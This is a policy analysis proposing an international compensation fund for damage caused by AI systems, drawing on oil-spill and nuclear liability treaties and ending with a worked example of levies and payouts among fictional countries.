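The 1971 Fund closed at the end of 2014. The union tried to enforce its judgment in London against the 1992 Fund, but in July 2015 the High Court ruled that the judgment did not concern that Fund, which was immune in any case (CMI Database). The member states may have been right about the deadline, but they were deciding whether their own Fund owed money. Its closure left the fishermen with a judgment and apparently nobody to collect from. The treaty for an AI fund should specify who takes over the fund's disputes if states replace it.

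### One country's courts for a nuclear accident

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC) has no assembly, director or claims office. Under the IAEA text of the convention, only the courts of the member state where the accident happens can hear claims. If nobody can establish where it happened, the courts of the reactor's home state hear them. The state whose courts hear the claims notifies the other members when it may need their money, and distributes that money under its own rules.

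Using existing national courts, as the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC) does, costs nothing between accidents. One court can add up all the claims before dividing the money, which avoids the conflicts that the oil Funds have had. Victims can claim from both the operator and the international fund in one lawsuit. This could be quick, but the CSC has never paid a claim, and an ordinary court might struggle with a caseload like the 40,000 claims that followed one oil spill in the Philippines.

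Claiming is harder for foreign victims. A farmer across the border has to find a lawyer in another country, perhaps translate years of accounts, and wait for a foreign court. The fishers from Johor who claimed about $1,100 each after the *Marine Honour* spill would probably not have done so if they had faced these obstacles. Reserving a share of the international fund for victims abroad does not make it cheaper for them to claim.

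They may also doubt the court's neutrality, even if its judges are independent, because the same government licensed the reactor, guarantees the first SDR 300 million and distributes the rest. Contributors also face the risk that a court will be generous to local victims because other countries are paying. The other members can take part in the proceedings against the operator, but afterwards they cannot reopen the merits and must accept the judgment unless it involved fraud, an unfair hearing or a breach of basic standards of justice.

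The oil rule would suit AI better than the nuclear rule. Under the nuclear rule, if drafters treated the incident as happening where the system runs, most foreign victims would have to sue in the United States or China. If nobody could trace the system, victims would have no state to sue in. The oil rule would need two changes. Each member should send all claims from one incident to a single court, as the 2003 review suggested, and should write the fund's power to pro-rate payments into national law.

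### Who votes in an AI fund

The oil Funds are a good precedent for giving companies a seat but no vote. The American nuclear operators' mutual is a precedent for giving them a vote, since its members own it and have their own money at stake. But an AI fund might have only a few large contributors, who would be voting on claims against their competitors or claims that exposed their own mistakes. If companies are only observers, the main danger is that they will be better prepared than the other participants. Hospitals, consumer groups and small businesses should therefore have observer seats too, with their travel paid.

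Sharing control between states is harder. If American companies supplied 70% of the levy, the United States would be unlikely to accept one vote among 60 or more. The Executive Committee's formula would help only a little, because AI has two dominant countries instead of 11 large importers. Another model is the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries. When its council votes, a decision needs support from 60% of the members and from members that account for 60% of the contributions.

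Under that rule the United States could block any decision alone, including a payment to people whom an American company had harmed. The double majority should therefore apply to levies and rules but not to claims. A state should also not vote on incidents involving its own companies or victims. This conflict can arise on the oil Committee, where Spain has sat since November 2025 while the *Prestige* case is still open.

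A limit on each country's share of contributions might make equal votes easier to accept. In the early years of the 1992 oil treaty, companies in any one country could not together owe more than 27.5% of the total, and companies elsewhere paid any excess. For AI, that excess would be large.

### Who declares an incident

Under the CSC, the state whose courts have jurisdiction has to report an accident. If an AI fund had the same rule, a government might hesitate to report that its leading AI company had hurt people abroad. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout.

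The oil fund Director's power to pay first and report later is a better precedent. An AI fund's Director should be able to declare an event, at a member's request or independently, and release a limited sum at once. Finding that oil came from a tanker is usually straightforward, but declaring that an AI model failed between two dates may be harder and could decide thousands of claims. A Director who hopes for reappointment might also hesitate to declare an event that would offend a large member. An independent panel should therefore review any refusal, and victims should be able to challenge the panel's decisions in court.

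### Investigating companies and armies

The oil treaty forbids the Fund to disclose information about individual contributors unless its work strictly requires it, for example in a lawsuit. An AI fund could protect developers' revenue figures, logs and model weights in the same way. The oil Funds rely heavily on governments to establish the facts, and after the *Gulfstream* spill they published guidance for states investigating ships of unknown ownership or insurance. An AI fund would need stronger powers of investigation, because the government best placed to investigate may be protecting the developer.

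Secret evidence is another problem because, under the CSC, a country can refuse to recognise a judgment if the losing side had no fair chance to present its case. An award based on logs that one side never saw could be refused recognition for the same reason. Each side should therefore have a lawyer who is allowed to read the confidential material, even if the client is not.

Both existing regimes avoid military secrets by excluding military activity. The CSC covers only reactors used for peaceful purposes. The oil treaty excludes warships, and other state-run ships if they were on purely non-commercial government service at the time of the spill. A test based on use at the time suits AI better, because an army and a hospital may use the same model. A government could still falsely describe a commercial system as military, or refuse to discuss it. The fund should therefore have to prove that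 the military exclusion applies, as with the war exclusion, so that victims do not lose compensation because a government stays silent.

### Emergency money and safety rules

The oil Fund can help before anyone files a claim. If a state asks, the Director helps it find equipment and specialists. The Director can also guarantee payment to foreign contractors for up to 60% of what the Fund expects to owe for preventive measures, or SDR 3 million (about $4 million), whichever is less. The state must repay whatever the Fund spends, and the Fund can deduct it from the state's compensation.

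A similar facility would be valuable for AI, because a country without its own security experts could use it to hire some while an AI agent was still doing damage. The amount should be higher, since a poor country might hesitate to borrow before it knew whether the fund would accept its claim. But a more generous facility might lead governments to call ordinary computer repairs an emergency.

The IMO and national governments set safety standards for ships, and the oil Funds' members seem to prefer leaving that work to them. In November 2025 Türkiye suggested that members share lists of reliable insurers, and some delegations answered that existing IMO rules were sufficient or that the IMO's own review should deal with the matter. AI has no equivalent body, so the members of an AI fund may want the fund to write the rules. Insurers have long set conditions for their clients, which gives the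 idea some support. But if a fund approved a developer's safeguards and they failed, the failure would embarrass its members, and the fund might be slower to pay the victims. It is safer for another body to write the standards and for the fund to charge more to companies that do not meet them.

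## Bringing a scheme into force and keeping its members

Governments can agree on a fund and then take decades to start it. Signing a treaty usually only signals a state's support, and the state is bound only after it ratifies or accedes. A treaty that creates a fund also sets conditions for entering into force, typically a minimum number of members and a minimum total quantity of whatever the levy is charged on. These conditions protect the first members from carrying the whole cost, but they also mean that a few states can delay the fund for everyone else by not joining.

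### Thirty-one years for chemical cargoes

Diplomats adopted the convention on hazardous and noxious substances (HNS) at the IMO in 1996. It covers fires and explosions as well as pollution, and reserves up to two thirds of the money for deaths and injuries. According to the IOPC Funds' *An Overview of the International Convention on Liability and Compensation for Damage* (2018), victims can claim even if nobody identifies the ship, provided they show a reasonable probability that one or more ships caused the damage. A similar rule would suit cases where nobody can trace the AI agent that caused the damage.

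The convention takes effect 18 months after it meets two conditions. It must have 12 members, four of them with merchant fleets of at least 2 million gross tons. The members must together have received at least 40 million tonnes of contributing cargo, meaning cargo that counts towards the levy, in the previous year.

The cargo condition was the main obstacle. A government can report crude oil using figures from a small number of refineries and terminals, but the 1996 text would also have required it to count packaged hazardous goods across a vast range of substances. For liquefied natural gas, the text charged whoever held title to the cargo, which might be a foreign company that no member state could force to pay. Some governments also ratified without sending any cargo figures.

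In 2010 states adopted a protocol to fix these problems. Under it, only bulk cargo counts towards the levy. The fund still covers damage from packaged goods, so the protocol raised the cap on the shipowner's liability for them by 15%, to a maximum of SDR 115 million. The receiver of a natural gas cargo pays the levy unless the titleholder has agreed to, and must still pay if the titleholder defaults. A state cannot join without submitting a cargo report, and a state that stops reporting before the treaty takes effect loses its membership until it submits the missing reports.

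Ratification was still slow. The International Chamber of Shipping's *The HNS Convention* (2026) attributes this to the work of setting up cargo reporting. Parts of the industry also had little reason to hurry. The insurer UK P&I Club's *Will the 2010 HNS Convention ever see the light of day* warned of a "drastic" increase in the liability of gas carriers' owners. By the end of 2025 only eight states had joined, and their cargo for 2024 totalled about 22 million tonnes, little more than half the required amount.

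The levy also gave each government a reason to wait for the others, because companies in the first member states would have had to share the cost of an accident among themselves. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden therefore agreed to ratify together. They did so in April 2026 and reported 27.8 million tonnes between them, according to the IOPC Funds' *Status of the 2010 HNS Convention* (2026). The other eight members' reports brought the total to 49.5 million tonnes. On 29 May the IMO confirmed that the members had met every condition, so the convention takes effect on 29 November 2027. Finland became the thirteenth member in June, according to the IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026).

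If the new HNS fund had to raise SDR 50 million after an accident, at the same rate for every tonne, the levy would be about SDR 1.01 a tonne across the 12 states that met the conditions. Across the original eight alone, it would have been SDR 2.31. The oil Fund could raise the same amount with a levy of less than SDR 0.04 a tonne. The HNS levy falls on a small base because the United States, China, Japan and India are all outside the HNS Convention.

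The HNS Fund will at least be cheap to run, because it will share the oil Funds' London office and Director. An AI fund could also begin inside an existing organisation. Its drafters should also ask governments to collect a trial year of AI revenue figures before they adopt the treaty, because the HNS drafters found out only after adoption that governments could not or would not produce the figures their scheme needed.

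### Eighteen years for the nuclear fund

To enter into force, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC) needed five members with a combined thermal reactor capacity of at least 400,000 megawatts. The United States ratified in 2008 and supplied most of that capacity, but the treaty took effect only after Japan joined in 2015, nearly 18 years after its adoption. If either country had stayed out, the treaty would probably still not be in force.

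Britain became the twelfth member on 1 January 2026. The table shows where the main nuclear states stand, based on lists from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and from *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a guide by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body.

| Position | States with nuclear power |
|---|---|
| Members of the CSC | Argentina, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, Romania, the United Arab Emirates, the United States |
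| Signed the CSC but have not ratified | Czechia, Ukraine |
| Members of an older nuclear liability treaty only | Belgium, Brazil, Finland, France, Russia, Spain, Sweden and others |
| In no nuclear liability treaty | China, Iran, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea |

Benin, Ghana, Montenegro and Morocco belong to the CSC but have no nuclear power. According to the IAEA's *Fifth Meeting on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025), the convention covered about 180 reactors, or 43% of those in operation, before Britain joined.

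France and its neighbours have little financial reason to join, because their own Brussels convention already promises victims far more. Britain belongs to both. *Notice of commencement*, a British government document, mentions the extra money for victims but also says that membership will give investors and suppliers more confidence and help new projects go ahead.

Poland's motive for joining is similar. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed letting Poland and Lithuania join. The European Parliament's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026) notes that an American consortium won the contract for Poland's first nuclear plant, and that membership would put Poland and the United States under common liability rules. Those rules protect suppliers from lawsuits. The convention therefore spreads partly because buyers want reactors from suppliers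 who want that protection, and foreign victims gain access to compensation as a result.

The CSC is also hard to change, and delay in a single parliament can still block the 2026 exemption for states without reactors. The oil treaties have a better method for raising their limits. The IMO's Legal Committee adopts the new amount by a two-thirds majority, and it takes effect 36 months later unless a quarter of the members object within the first 18 months. An AI treaty would need at least that much flexibility, and probably a shorter wait.

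### How the first oil fund ended

The 1971 Fund lost members because they moved to a better one, the 1992 Fund. The 1992 treaty required them to leave the old regime once the new one covered 750 million tonnes of oil, and a large group left in May 1998. The remaining members faced the same risk of a major spill, with far fewer companies to pay for it.

The 1971 treaty would have stayed in force until fewer than three members remained. In 2000 states agreed to end it sooner, when membership fell below 25, and it ended on 24 May 2002. The Fund then stopped covering new spills but continued to deal with old ones until its remaining members closed it at the end of 2014.

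Others besides the Venezuelan fishermen with a judgment over the *Plate Princess* were left unpaid. The tanker *Nissos Amorgos* ran aground near Maracaibo in February 1997 and spilled about 3,600 tonnes of crude oil. A Venezuelan court ordered the ship's owner, its master and its insurer, Gard, to pay the state roughly $60 million. Gard argued that the 1971 Fund should pay everything above the owner's liability cap. The Fund's members disagreed, and Gard sued in London. The High Court ruled in October 2014 that the Fund was largely immune, and the Fund ceased to exist two months later.

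The members may have been right that the Fund owed nothing, but the insurers had a fair complaint. Insurers often pay victims early because they expect the Fund to reimburse them, and they have less reason to pay early if the Fund can close during a dispute. An AI treaty should therefore keep its fund open until a court has decided the last claim.

Contributors also need protection from other members' departures. Under the 1992 treaty, a member that thinks a departure will sharply increase the levy can call a special session of the Assembly. If the Assembly agrees, any other member can leave on the same date. This rule is fair to companies that would otherwise face much larger bills, but if one or two payers provided most of an AI fund's money, one departure could prompt others and cause the fund to collapse. A long notice period, with continued liability for incidents during it, would be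 safer.

### Missing reports and doubtful insurance

A fund can also weaken while its membership grows. According to the IOPC Funds, 30 members of the 1992 Fund had oil reports missing at the end of 2025, and seven of them were missing more than five years' worth. The Fund could defer payment to 16 governments.

The HNS Convention is stricter. Once it is in force, nobody in a state with overdue reports can claim, except for death or injury, and the state must cover any loss that its missing reports cause the fund. The first rule punishes victims for their government's failure to report. An AI fund should copy only the second, which makes the government pay.

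Uninsured tankers are a more expensive problem. Comité Maritime International's *The IOPC Funds* gives an estimate of 600 to 1,100 ships for the "dark fleet", which carries sanctioned oil, often with doubtful insurance. Some of these ships switch off their tracking signals or send false positions. Even an honest insurer might be unable to pay after a spill of Russian oil, because sanctions could prevent it from opening the necessary bank account.

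The 1992 Fund would then have to pay the owner's share as well as its own. For a tanker of 60,000 gross tons, that share is about SDR 39 million, or $53 million. The Fund could demand the money back, but earlier attempts have been discouraging. After the *Alfa I* sank near Piraeus in 2012, the Fund paid the main clean-up contractor €12 million and claimed €5.26 million from the ship's insurer, which later went into liquidation. By late 2025 the Fund had won its case in the Greek Supreme Court, and buyers had been found for two of the insurer's buildings, for about €575,000 in total. After the *Nesa R3* sank off Oman in 2013, neither the owner nor the insurer met its obligations, and the Fund expects to recover little or nothing.

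Honest contributors pay for these failures. The Russian delegation told the Funds' members in November 2025 that sanctions were illegal and were damaging the regime. The Funds cannot settle that dispute between governments, and they still have to pay victims. An AI fund would have the same difficulty if sanctions prevented an American or Chinese developer from paying a foreign claimant.

Contributors may also leave if they think another industry is paying too little. Under the tanker owners' voluntary agreements, STOPIA and TOPIA, owners and oil receivers must correct the balance if a ten-year review finds that either side has borne more than 60% of the cost of claims. A review was due in 2026. An AI treaty could use the same test for developers and the businesses that deploy their systems.

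### Why the United States built its own oil fund

American diplomats helped negotiate higher limits for the oil treaties in 1984. To enter into force, the new fund treaty needed members that together received 600 million tonnes of oil a year, a total that was hard to reach without the United States. In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska. Congress rejected the treaties and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

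Critics in Congress thought the treaties' limits were too low and too hard to break. They also objected that membership would override the laws of coastal states, some of which imposed unlimited liability. The 1990 Act left those laws in place and allowed a federal trust fund to spend up to $1 billion on one spill, more than ten times the 1971 Fund's ceiling.

The American fund gets its money mainly from a tax on each barrel of oil, which Congress has to renew. Congress let the tax lapse for all of 2019, so a national fund can lose its income too. The American fund is also a poor substitute for an international one because foreign claimants generally qualify only if a treaty or agreement provides for it, or if the US government certifies that their country offers Americans a comparable remedy.

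In 1992 the other states went ahead without the United States, adopting much the same limits with a lower entry condition of 450 million tonnes, and the new fund treaty took effect in 1996. Drafters of an AI treaty should remember the 1984 version, because an entry condition that can't be met unless one particular country joins gives that country a veto.

The United States did join the CSC, which suited it better. The treaty protects American reactor suppliers from lawsuits abroad, limits the American contribution and has a special clause that lets the United States keep its own system of nuclear liability. This suggests that the United States might accept an AI treaty that protected its exporters and did not override stricter state laws. But victims would lose a lot if that protection included a low cap on liability.

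### Proof of insurance at the port

A treaty can reach companies whose governments have not joined it. Members of the 1992 liability convention must require tankers that use their ports to carry the compulsory insurance certificate, whatever flag they fly. The HNS Convention has a similar rule for the cargoes it covers. If the flag state has not joined, any member can issue the certificate, and the other members must accept it. The IMO estimates that about 65,000 ships will need one.

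The United States showed how effectively a country can enforce a scheme by controlling access to its market. Its Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required ships over 300 gross tons to prove that they could pay for oil spills. The main shipping insurers refused to provide the guarantees because they feared direct lawsuits with few defences. When the rule took effect for tankers at the end of 1994, new companies sold the guarantees and oil kept arriving, because shipowners would not give up the American market.

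A certificate is useful only if the insurer behind it is reliable. In December 2024 the container ship *Amnah* sank at its dock near Istanbul. The Comoros had issued its certificate on the basis of a Chilean company's policy. The harbour master had confirmed the policy on the company's website, but the company later denied it, and the port operator paid to remove the ship. Türkiye now requires insurers of foreign ships to register, name a local representative, and provide evidence of reinsurance and a credit rating.

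Port rules also do not cover ships that never call at a member's port. A tanker can pass close to a coast on its way elsewhere, and coastal states have limited rights to stop it. AI poses a similar problem, because an agent can damage a system in a country where its operator sells nothing.

### A contract instead of a treaty

Companies can also accept liability directly. After the *Torrey Canyon* spill, seven oil companies drew up an agreement called TOVALOP, under which tanker owners promised to reimburse governments for clean-up costs. It took effect in 1969, before any of the oil treaties. Cargo owners added a second layer of compensation, CRISTAL, in 1971. The companies ended both in 1997, once the treaties had largely replaced them.

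Biotechnology companies did something similar with an agreement called the Compact, which BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta drew up while governments were negotiating the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, a treaty on damage from genetically modified organisms. If a company's organism harms biodiversity, a state can take the company to binding arbitration without a treaty.

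| | Supplementary Protocol | Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted or in effect | Adopted 2010, in force 2018 | In effect since 2010 |
| Who has duties | Member states, which must make operators respond to damage | The companies that signed |
| Who can act | The government of the affected member state, under its own law | Any state that accepts the arbitration rules |
| Source of the money | The operator; there is no fund | The company, up to limits in the contract |
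| Main gap | Operators in countries outside the treaty | Companies that did not sign |

The Protocol took more than seven years to collect the 40 ratifications it needed. It lets each member decide whether to make insurance compulsory. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which grow much of the world's genetically modified crops, do not belong to the biosafety treaty that the Protocol supplements. The Compact is therefore better at reaching American companies.

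It is much weaker at compensating people. Neither a farmer who loses income nor a patient can use it. The state must prove a significant, measurable change in biodiversity and show that the company's organism caused it. No state is known to have made a claim, so nobody knows how the arbitration would work. The companies may also have hoped that a contract would make a stricter treaty seem unnecessary. Mergers have since reduced the six companies to four, which shows why such a contract has to bind whoever buys a signatory.

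A similar contract for AI would be easier to get than a treaty, because a handful of developers supply most of the market and no parliament would have to ratify it. It should let individuals and hospitals claim, and require developers to accept strict liability up to a stated sum, keep logs and give them to the arbitrators. Developers might sign to avoid facing different laws in each country, or because large customers insisted. The contract could start compensating victims within a year or two, but it would not cover anonymous agents or developers that refused to sign. Those cases would still need a treaty, so governments should treat the contract as an interim measure, as TOVALOP turned out to be.

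### A fund without the United States or China

Like the oil Funds' levy, a levy on AI sales in member states would still bring in money if the United States and China stayed out.

Suppose AI companies earn $400 billion a year worldwide, with 45% from customers in the United States, 15% from China and 40% from everywhere else. If every country except the United States and China joined, the levy would apply to $160 billion. A rate of 0.5% would raise $800 million a year, and a ceiling of 10% of revenue would be $16 billion. If the countries that joined accounted for only half of that $160 billion, the fund would have $400 million a year and a ceiling of $8 billion. Either amount would be enough for many incidents, though not for the largest.

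The absence of the United States and China would hurt the fund's investigations more than its income. Members could not compel a developer to hand over records held in California or Beijing, and courts there might refuse to enforce the fund's recourse claims. A levy on sales would also raise little from Chinese developers of open-weight models.

Members could solve part of this problem by controlling access to their markets. A member could require any company that sells AI services there to hold a certificate of insurance, appoint a local agent who can accept lawsuits, pay the levy and agree to give the fund its logs. Governments can't detain software as they can a ship, but they can forbid banks, hospitals and public agencies to buy from a company without a certificate. They can also act through app stores, cloud providers and payment companies. These measures would work against OpenAI,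 which sells to customers in many countries, even when one of its test agents causes the damage, but not against someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

The main risk is retaliation. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which fell mostly on American technology companies. Canada abandoned the tax a day before the first payments were due. A compensation levy would be easier to defend, because local companies would pay it too and the money would go to victims, but that might not persuade the US government. Small countries should therefore join together, as four European states did with the HNS Convention. Any developer would find it hard to abandon a group that included the European Union.

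An insurance requirement is probably the best place to start. Governments already require foreign ships to carry insurance, so the principle is familiar, and the requirement would not send money to a foreign institution. The levy could follow once enough countries had joined to keep the rate low.

### Compensation and the diplomacy of 2026

Diplomacy on AI has so far concentrated on preventing accidents. In September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. Neither government is known to have proposed compensation for people harmed in other countries. The channel might still help victims indirectly if it led the two governments to confirm publicly what had happened and whose system was involved.

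The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires members to provide remedies when AI systems violate human rights. It has no liability rule for developers and no fund, so victims still depend on national courts.

Finland and Norway's 2026 call on frontier AI (the most capable systems) is a political statement, so it cannot oblige a developer to pay anyone. But the two countries would be natural founders of a fund. Both belong to the HNS Convention, the Supplementary Fund for oil spills and the Brussels convention on nuclear accidents, so their officials already know how to report cargo, collect levies and share the cost of another country's accident.

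## A worked example: one AI incident, three countries

The countries, companies and accident in this example are fictional, and all the numbers are illustrative. The fund's rules combine features of the oil and nuclear schemes.

A developer in Harland sells an AI agent that manages computer systems for banks and hospitals. The agent makes a faulty change that halts payments and hospital systems for several days in Harland and in two other member states, Pellia and Quarra. Patients miss treatment, shops cannot take cards and some records disappear. The fund accepts claims worth $15 billion.

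| Loss, $ billion | Harland | Pellia | Quarra | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death and injury | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Income lost by direct users | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Restoring data and systems | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Total | 9.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 15.0 |

The treaty caps the developer's liability at $1 billion, the amount of insurance it must carry. A levy on AI companies provides up to $5 billion more, so victims have up to $6 billion to share.

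### Sharing the $6 billion

If the fund pays every claimant the same percentage of their loss, each receives 40%, which comes to $3.6 billion for Harland's victims, $1.6 billion for Pellia's and $0.8 billion for Quarra's. Paying the death and injury claims in full first would take $2 billion and leave everyone else with about 31% of their losses.

Under the rule in the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC), half of the industry's $5 billion would be reserved for losses outside the developer's home state. The insurance and the other half would go to all victims in proportion to their losses.

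| $ billion | Victims in Harland | Victims in Pellia and Quarra |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance (1.0) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Unreserved half of the levy (2.5) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Reserved half of the levy (2.5) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Total received | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Share of losses paid | 23% | 65% |

The reserve moves $1.5 billion from victims in Harland to victims abroad. A shop in Harland that lost $10,000 would receive about $2,300, and a shop in Pellia with the same loss would receive $6,500.

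### What the companies pay

Four AI companies operate in the member states, with yearly revenues of $60 billion, $40 billion, $20 billion and $5 billion. The treaty exempts any company with revenue below $10 billion, so the levy applies to the other three companies' combined revenue of $120 billion. Raising $5 billion takes a levy of about 4.2% of one year's revenue, or 0.83% a year for five years.

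| Company's revenue | Home state | Owed if paid in one year | Owed each year over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | Harland | $2.5 billion | $500 million |
| $40 billion | Harland | $1.67 billion | $333 million |
| $20 billion | Pellia | $833 million | $167 million |
| $5 billion | Harland | Nothing | Nothing |

The exemption costs the others little. Without it the rate would be 4%, and the smallest company would owe $200 million.

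If the levy is spread over five years, the fund has to borrow to pay victims at once. At 5% interest, with $1 billion of the loan repaid at the end of each year, interest would total $750 million and raise the levy to about 0.96% a year.

If the $40 billion company made the faulty agent, its levy would be $1.67 billion for an accident that did $15 billion of damage, while its larger competitor, which did nothing wrong, would owe $2.5 billion. The larger company would therefore have good reason to insist on a strong right of recourse against a reckless developer.

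### Would Harland sign?

Harland's companies would pay $4.17 billion of the levy, and Harland's victims would receive $1.5 billion of it. Harland could do better for its own people with a national fund, because the same levy on the same two companies, spent only at home, would raise its victims' share from 23% to about 53%.

The United States did accept this rule for nuclear accidents. In May 2008 it became the fourth country to ratify the CSC (UN News, *United States ratification puts nuclear pact close to entry into force*, 2008). But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because the nuclear fund is tiny compared with what the American domestic scheme can raise, whereas the shared fund in the AI example is nearly all the money available.

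American suppliers also gained protection from lawsuits. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *Congress Must Implement CSC Treaty to Reinvigorate U.S. Nuclear Industry*, Spencer (2007) argued that unlimited liability in American courts virtually barred these suppliers from nuclear projects abroad. Harland's developers might welcome similar protection.

The limit on each country's contribution was another inducement. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Supplemental Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, the negotiators accepted a smaller fund because major nuclear countries might otherwise not ratify. The limit would not help Harland here, because Harland's own company caused the accident. If the Pellian company had caused it, a limit of one third would cut the bill for Harland's companies from $4.17 billion to $1.67 billion, and the industry's total from $5 billion to $2.5 billion.

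Harland would probably refuse a reserve of one half. A reserve of one fifth would be easier to accept, because victims abroad would receive 50% of their losses and victims in Harland 33%.

If the AI treaty copied the CSC's option of removing the reserve by doubling the first tier, Harland could use it by promising $1 billion on top of the developer's insurance. All victims would then receive about 47%, down from 65% for those abroad. Harland's victims would get $2.1 billion more, at a cost to its government of only $1 billion. The exchange is fairer in the nuclear treaty because that treaty's national tier is larger than its international fund. Here, Harland would have to guarantee $3.75 billion to leave victims abroad no worse off. Drafters should therefore set the required guarantee as a proportion of the industry's money.

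### If Harland stays out

If the treaty charged companies through their home states and Harland did not join, the Pellian company would be the only contributor. Raising $5 billion would take 25% of its revenue for one year, or 5% a year for five. The company would have a strong reason to lobby against the treaty or to move to Harland.

A ceiling of 10% of contributors' revenue would protect it by limiting the fund to $2 billion. The fund would no longer cover Harland's victims. If the insurer still shared its $1 billion among all victims, those in Pellia and Quarra would receive $2.4 billion between them, or 40%, the same as with Harland inside and no reserve. Their governments could therefore refuse to give up the reserve entirely without risking much in an accident like this one, although a larger accident would soon exhaust such a small fund.

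The alternative is to charge every company for its sales in member states. If Pellia, Quarra and the other members accounted for 40% of the three larger companies' revenue, the levy would apply to $48 billion of sales and the rate would be 10.4%, or about 2.1% a year for five years. The exemption would have to depend on worldwide revenue. Otherwise the Pellian company, with $8 billion of sales in member states, would be exempt.

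### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change | Accepted losses, $ billion | Money, $ billion | Everyone's share without a reserve | Share abroad with the reserve | Share in Harland with the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 40% | 65% | 23% |
| The definition excludes data loss | 10 | 6 | 60% | 98% | 35% |
| The model is open-weight and no solvent developer exists | 15 | 5 | 33% | 58% | 17% |
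| Victims can prove causation for only half the claims | 7.5 | 6 | 80% | 100% | 67% |

None of these changes reduces what contributors pay, because accepted losses stay above $6 billion in every row. If there is no reserve, excluding data loss moves $2 billion from the people who lost data to the other claimants. A clinic that lost only its records would get nothing instead of 40% of its loss. The levy would fall only if the accident were smaller or far more claims failed. For example, if victims could prove only a quarter of the claims, the fund would need $2.75 billion and the levy rate would be 2.3%.

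**No solvent developer.** The open-weight case assumes that the model's publisher was based in Harland and has gone bankrupt without insurance. If the first tier falls short of the required amount, the CSC cuts the unreserved half by the same percentage as the shortfall and adds the difference to the reserve. With a first tier of zero, the whole $5 billion would go first to victims abroad, who would receive 83%, while victims in Harland would receive nothing. The rule was meant for countries still building up their national tier in the treaty's first ten years, and an AI treaty should leave it out. If nobody knew who had published the model or who was running it, no country would count as home, and everyone would receive 33%.

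The last row assumes that victims prove causation in half the claims, both at home and abroad. The reserve then has $0.9 billion left after paying victims abroad in full. Under the CSC, any such balance goes to victims at home, according to the U.S. Department of State's analysis.

Victims abroad might well find it harder to prove their losses. Suppose the fund accepted $6 billion of claims from Harland but only $1.5 billion from Pellia and Quarra, where people had lost $6 billion. The reserve would still pay the accepted claims abroad in full, but victims there would recover only a quarter of their losses, while Harland's victims would recover half of theirs. Better rules on proof would then help people abroad more than a larger reserve.

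### How close the figures are to real ones

The two largest companies in the example are somewhat smaller than their real counterparts. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion, a rate of about $68 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The OpenAI figure combines active subscriptions with a projection of recent use, so a fund could not simply use it to bill the company.

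The choice of year would matter more than the rate. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion. If an accident happened in December 2026, an AI fund that based its charges on the calendar year before the incident, as the oil Funds do, would exempt Anthropic. Anthropic would owe roughly $1.5 billion if the fund charged 4.2% of its revenue over the latest twelve months, about $35 billion, and $2.8 billion if the fund annualized Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Revenue over the latest four quarters is probably the fairest basis, since it is recent and one unusual quarter cannot distort it much.

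Revenue growth also makes any fixed rate go out of date. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Raising $5 billion from the two companies would have taken 17% of that revenue in January and under 5% in August. The required share may not keep falling that fast, because Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*) and OpenAI's annualized revenue hardly moved in October and November.

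The $20 billion company is a guess, because the older technology companies do not publish a comparable number. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports $76.8 billion for the quarter from its "Agents and Infra" segment, which includes Azure, its cloud service. In the same quarter Azure took in $33.2 billion and Google's cloud division $30.7 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026), but both figures include ordinary computing. If the levy counted Microsoft's whole segment, about $307 billion a year, on top of the example's $120 billion, Microsoft would owe $3.6 billion of the $5 billion. If it counted only revenue that Microsoft labelled as coming from AI models, Microsoft might owe almost nothing.

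A company owes a levy on revenue even when it makes no profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and a levy of 0.83% would have added $141 million to that loss.

The $1 billion of insurance is optimistic. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the filing's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. The banks and hospitals may themselves be uninsured, since American insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO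 Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. If the developer had only a $50 million policy, the most that Munich Re sells, everyone's share without a reserve would fall from 40% to 34%.

The cap on liability hurts victims far more than that. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to pay the whole $15 billion. If a company that rich caused the accident, victims would lose 60% of their compensation only because the treaty capped what the company owed. But OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, so after a disaster its suppliers might compete with victims for what was left.

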